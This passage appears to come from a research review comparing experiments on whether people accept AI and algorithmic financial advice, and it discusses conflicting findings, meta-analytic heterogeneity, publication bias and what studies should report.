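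3. What people knew about the AI's accuracy. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes doubting an algorithm's ability from disliking algorithms. Good evidence of accuracy should remove the doubt but not the dislike, so aversion that disappears once people see the evidence was probably doubt.
4. The stakes. Some experiments pay a few cents, some let people lose money and some involve real savings.
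5. Who took part. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, tended to gain less from AI than other people did.
6. Which system people used, and when. The date of publication can mislead. The Swedish experiment dates from 2019, but Holzmeister and colleagues published it in a journal in 2023.
7. What the researchers measured. It might be acceptance, accuracy, risk, returns or a feeling of trust.

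If two studies differ in the choice, the comparator or the outcome, they probably answered different questions, so their findings may not conflict. If they match on all three, any difference in knowledge, stakes, people or system might explain conflicting findings, but that explanation still needs to be tested.

The gap may also be due to chance. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by an estimated 10 percentage points in one experiment and 4 in another, each with a standard error of 4. Only the 10-point result is statistically significant. But the two estimates differ by just 6 points, with a standard error of about 5.7, so the results are consistent with each other.

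### The main studies side by side

| Study | What people chose | Compared with | What they knew | People and stakes | System and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzmeister and colleagues | Whether to hand over 25 decisions | Finance professionals | The algorithm would maximise expected profit at their risk level | 550 Swedes, small gains and no losses | Simple optimiser, 2019 | 38% delegated to the algorithm, 17% to 26% to professionals |
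| Filiz and colleagues | Whether to hand over each of four decisions | Their own judgement | The robo-adviser used all the information optimally | 160 German students, a few euros | Simple optimiser, published 2022 | 40% of decisions delegated |
| Germann and Merkle | Which manager to use | A human fund manager | Both managers' returns | Young adults, pay tied to results | Investment algorithm, published 2023 | No strong preference |
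| Rossi and Utkus | Whether to join a service that trades automatically | Their own earlier portfolios | The plan, which an adviser explained | 55,202 Vanguard clients, own savings | Portfolio software, 2015–17 | Average Sharpe ratio up 16% |
| Bianchi and Brière | Whether to approve proposed trades | People who considered the service but declined | Their target and the proposed trades | French employees, own savings | Rule-based alerts, 2017–21 | Alerts greatly increased rebalancing |
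| Choi and colleagues | How far to revise a portfolio | A different AI recommendation | An AI had used the same product table | 400 Korean employees, bonus of up to $22 | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, 2024 | Pass-through of 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether to revise loan decisions | Advice from an AI alone | The banker's pay rewarded advice in their interest | 130 German bank customers, a chance of real payoffs on €100 | Neural network, 2021 | Agreement 15.5 points higher with a banker |
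| Greig and colleagues | Whether to quit a service | Clients of other advisers | Their own returns | About 50,000 Vanguard clients, own savings | Portfolio software, 2014–18 | 27% lower quit rate with high-retention advisers |
| Greubel and colleagues | Which of two funds to buy | Human advisers, or no advice | Nothing about the chatbot's instructions | People online, less than nine pence on average | GPT-5 mini, published 2026 | Pass-through of 53% for the chatbot, 31% for untrained people |
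| Boulu-Reshef and colleagues | Whether to accept a risk level | The same advice without a chart | What typically mattered at that level | 4,645 French savings contracts, own savings | Robo-adviser, published 2026 | No detectable effect on acceptance |
| Bauer and colleagues | Whether to lend to a stranger | The same AI without explanations | The prediction, with or without reasons | 607 laypeople, 10 units of money | Machine-learning model, published 2023 | 57.5% right with explanations, 63.1% without |

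### Conflicts that dissolve

The Swedish and German delegation experiments compare algorithms with different alternatives, so their findings do not contradict each other. The same person could prefer an algorithm to a professional and still prefer their own judgement to both.

Differing definitions of "algorithm aversion" add to the confusion. Antoniou cites three: avoiding an algorithm after watching it perform, even though it beats human forecasters; refusing to use a superior algorithm because it seems imperfect; and discounting a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person. The German students arguably refused a superior algorithm, but the experiment didn't test whether they discounted its advice more than a person's.

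In Antoniou's own experiment, participants judged whether answers to five economics questions were right. They were told that the answers came from human economists or from AI chatbots, and they didn't systematically favour the humans. This doesn't contradict the German result, because people don't give up control when they judge an answer.

The findings on explanations also appear to conflict, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had none, and found that AI improved performance more in experiments where it explained its answers. Bauer and colleagues compared two groups that both had AI, and found that explanations made decisions worse. Both can be true. If people were right 55% of the time alone, 65% with AI and 62% with AI that explained its answers, the explanations would reduce accuracy, but people would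 still do better than they did alone. The experiments with explanations may also have used better AI or easier tasks, which could account for the larger improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

The French study found that approving each trade reduced savers' returns very little on average. This seems to conflict with Rossi and Utkus's case for automatic execution, but only the French study measured the difference. All of the Vanguard clients in Rossi and Utkus's study had automatic trading, so it can't show how much return they would have lost by approving each trade.

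In the study of 165 Americans, people with low financial literacy trusted robo-advisers more, yet Nourallah and colleagues note that robo-advisers don't appeal to this group. The two findings are compatible because someone can trust an imagined service without opening an account with a real one.

### Conflicts that remain

It is still unclear whether people are more easily persuaded by a human or an AI. In Germany, customers followed advice more when a banker was involved, but in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot influenced people more than human advisers did.

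The studies differ in many ways, including the much larger stakes at the German bank, but the difference between the AI systems may matter most. The bank's AI gave a bare recommendation, and on four loans the banker's advice was identical. GPT-5 mini and the people it competed with each wrote their own arguments. Perhaps people prefer a human source when the advice is the same, but a chatbot overcomes that preference by arguing better.

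That explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it. A bank could test it by showing all its customers the same argument from a chatbot and adding a banker's name for a random half. The banker would need to check the argument first, or the name would mislead customers.

Another unresolved conflict is whether explanations make people overrule AI more or less often. In the lending game run by Bauer and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to overrule the AI about very competitive borrowers. In the credit experiment by He and colleagues, people who could explore explanations overruled the AI less, even when it was wrong. Both experiments involved laypeople and loans and compared explanations with no explanations.

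One possible reason is that the bars in the lending game often confirmed what people already believed and so gave them an excuse to overrule the prediction, while the chatbots and dashboard made people feel they understood the AI. The chatbots and dashboard were also interactive, unlike the bars. A firm can't tell from these experiments whether explanations would make its own clients or advisers rely on the AI more or less, so it would have to run a test.

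### What three reviews found

Aksu and colleagues searched three databases for studies of human–AI decision-making in banking and finance, and only 13 qualified. That averages about four studies for each of the three ways of arranging the work, and fewer if they are also separated by task, country or type of AI. The review describes incentives and AI literacy as decisive, but 13 studies are too few to treat this as more than a promising hypothesis.

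It also found that human-centred outcomes were partly independent of how well people did the task. Two studies of the same arrangement could therefore both be right if one found that it suits the people who work with it and the other found that it produces worse decisions.

Mirabile and colleagues reviewed a much broader literature. They began with 430 records and kept 114 publications on trust in human–AI collaboration in finance, not all of which are experiments on decisions. They sorted the papers into six groups by shared references, then read the five most influential in each group. Based on the methods they list, 13 of those 30 papers are reviews, eight are surveys and only five are experiments with human participants.

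The meaning of trust also varies between papers. It can refer to a chatbot's ability and empathy, to compliance and auditing, or to confidence in blockchain records of a food supply chain. A finding that "transparency increases trust" could be about any of these. The search also required the word "trust" or a close variant and deliberately left out "reliance" and "adoption" as alternatives, so it would have missed an experiment that measured only whether people followed the advice.

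Nourallah and colleagues find two streams of research on robo-advisers. Asset management researchers try to design better ones, while behavioural researchers study who adopts them and whether their advice is biased. Findings that an algorithm builds excellent portfolios and that few people use it don't conflict. But households benefit only if the advice is good and they act on it, so neither finding alone can show how much they would gain.

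Other fields have similar problems. *In the Shadow of Judgment*, a review of 1,493 articles on human–AI decision-making, also found that unclear concepts make the research hard to combine. It distinguishes 13 areas of application, four levels of decision, eight roles for AI and six for humans. These categories allow 2,496 combinations, more than the number of articles, although many of the combinations would make no sense in practice.

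### When an average is useful

A meta-analysis averages results, which makes sense only if the studies estimate the same kind of effect. The average of the Swedish 38% and the German 40% is 39%, but it means little because the alternative to the algorithm differed between the two studies. Converting results to standard deviations puts them on one scale but, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, doesn't make a gain in speed as valuable as a gain in accuracy.

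The simplest method assumes a common effect, meaning that every study measures the same true number and the results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis instead assumes that

result = average effect + the study's own departure from it + sampling error

The spread of those departures is called heterogeneity, and their standard deviation is usually written as *τ*. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) uses this method because its studies differ in their samples, designs and measures. It also runs a separate analysis for each type of response that at least five studies measured.

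A common measure of heterogeneity is

I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + typical sampling variance)

I² is the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. In the October 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, it was 93% when they compared people using AI with people alone, and 94% when the comparison was with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

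I² doesn't show how large the differences are, because the same spread produces a higher percentage when the studies are bigger. A prediction interval does. It gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall:

prediction interval ≈ average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

People working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, with a standard error (SE) of about 0.085. If a typical experiment had 120 people in each of two groups, its sampling variance would be about 2 ÷ 120, or 0.017, and an I² of 94% would imply a *τ* (the standard deviation of true effects across settings) of about 0.5. The prediction interval would then run from −1.4 to +0.7, and the combination would beat the better of the two alone in about one setting in four. If the typical group had 3,000 people, the same I² would imply a *τ* of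 only 0.1 and an interval from −0.6 to −0.1.

The smaller group size is probably closer to reality, since the Korean experiment had 100 people in each of its four groups. The average loss is therefore a reason for an adviser firm to run its own test, not a forecast of the result. The average also depends partly on unusual experiments, since the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers from the 54 experiments.

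Predicting the result of a repeat study is difficult even with the right formulas. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compares four statistical models for doing this. All four became less accurate as heterogeneity between studies increased, and one kind of 95% interval contained the new result less than 95% of the time for all four models.

### Missing results and changing models

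Researchers and journals may be less likely to publish results that aren't statistically significant. Suppose an explanation improves decisions by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 50 people in each of two groups. Only about one team in six will find a statistically significant improvement, and those improvements will average about 0.5 standard deviations. If journals publish only those results, readers will think the effect is two and a half times as large as it is. With 800 people in each group, nearly every team would find a significant improvement, and the average would be close to 0.2.

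Larger effects in smaller studies are a warning sign that some studies may be missing. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when they compared people using AI with people alone. A standard method for estimating the number of missing studies found none, but they say this doesn't fully settle whether any are missing.

Publication bias or a real difference between participants could explain why large experiments found smaller effects. Crowdworkers are easy to recruit in large numbers, and they tended to gain less from AI. Ignoring publication bias is still risky. In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, models that didn't correct for it overestimated the results of repeat studies more often than models that did.

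Because AI changes, even a perfect average of past experiments may describe systems nobody uses any more. Vaccaro and colleagues rerun their search and analysis on a schedule, which reduces the lag behind current systems but doesn't remove it. Grouping the results by generation of model would show whether the effect is growing or shrinking, which a single average would hide.

Far more people ask an AI about money now than in 2019, so repeating the Swedish experiment today could produce a different result even with the same algorithm.

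Repeating a study with the same model may not produce the same advice. GPT-4o gave the portfolio used in the Korean experiment in only 16 of 100 attempts, so a team that repeated the experiment but asked only once would have about an 84% chance of testing a different recommendation.

### What a study should report

Many apparent conflicts would be easier to resolve if researchers reported:

- each person's first and final choice, including those who changed nothing
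- the exact advice, along with the model, date, settings and request that produced it
- how accurate the advice was, and what people knew about its accuracy
- how much people could gain or lose
- every screen they saw
- how well the AI and the people did separately, if the study is about performance

Anyone can calculate all three headline figures from the ten investors' first choices, their final choices and the advice they received. A firm that can't publish its clients' records could still report how many people didn't move toward the advice, how many moved part of the way and how many moved all the way.

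Choi and colleagues come close to this standard. They registered their plan in advance and give both recommendations in full, along with the settings they used and the requests they sent to the models.

In the Korean experiment, the design of the table in which people made their final choice could easily affect the results. One column held the person's earlier portfolio, another held the AI's, and the column for the new portfolio started at zero, so even people who wanted to change nothing apparently had to enter their percentages again. If another service filled in the AI's portfolio and asked for one click, many more people might accept it in full, and a reader who hadn't seen the screens might attribute the increase to a better model. The table was also too large for a phone, so the experiment can't show how people would respond on a small screen.

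### The case for varied designs

One good argument against making all studies alike is that if every team copied the Korean experiment, researchers would learn a lot about one table of eleven products but very little about advice in general. Any flaw in the design would also affect every result.

Varied designs can show how widely a finding holds. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in two analyses whose experiments hardly overlap and mostly involve different kinds of AI. That agreement is more convincing than agreement among the same number of experiments on a single task would be.

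But variety helps much less when several things change at once. No two studies in the table of main experiments differ on only one of the seven checks, so when their results diverge, it is hard to say why. Research teams could share a basic task, such as the household's $12,000 sale, and agree on what each will vary.

If each of the seven checks had two settings, there would be 128 combinations. Eight well-chosen combinations would be enough to estimate each check's separate effect if the effects simply add up. They may not, since the value of a banker's name could depend on how well the AI argues. Testing that would take more combinations, but still far fewer than 128.
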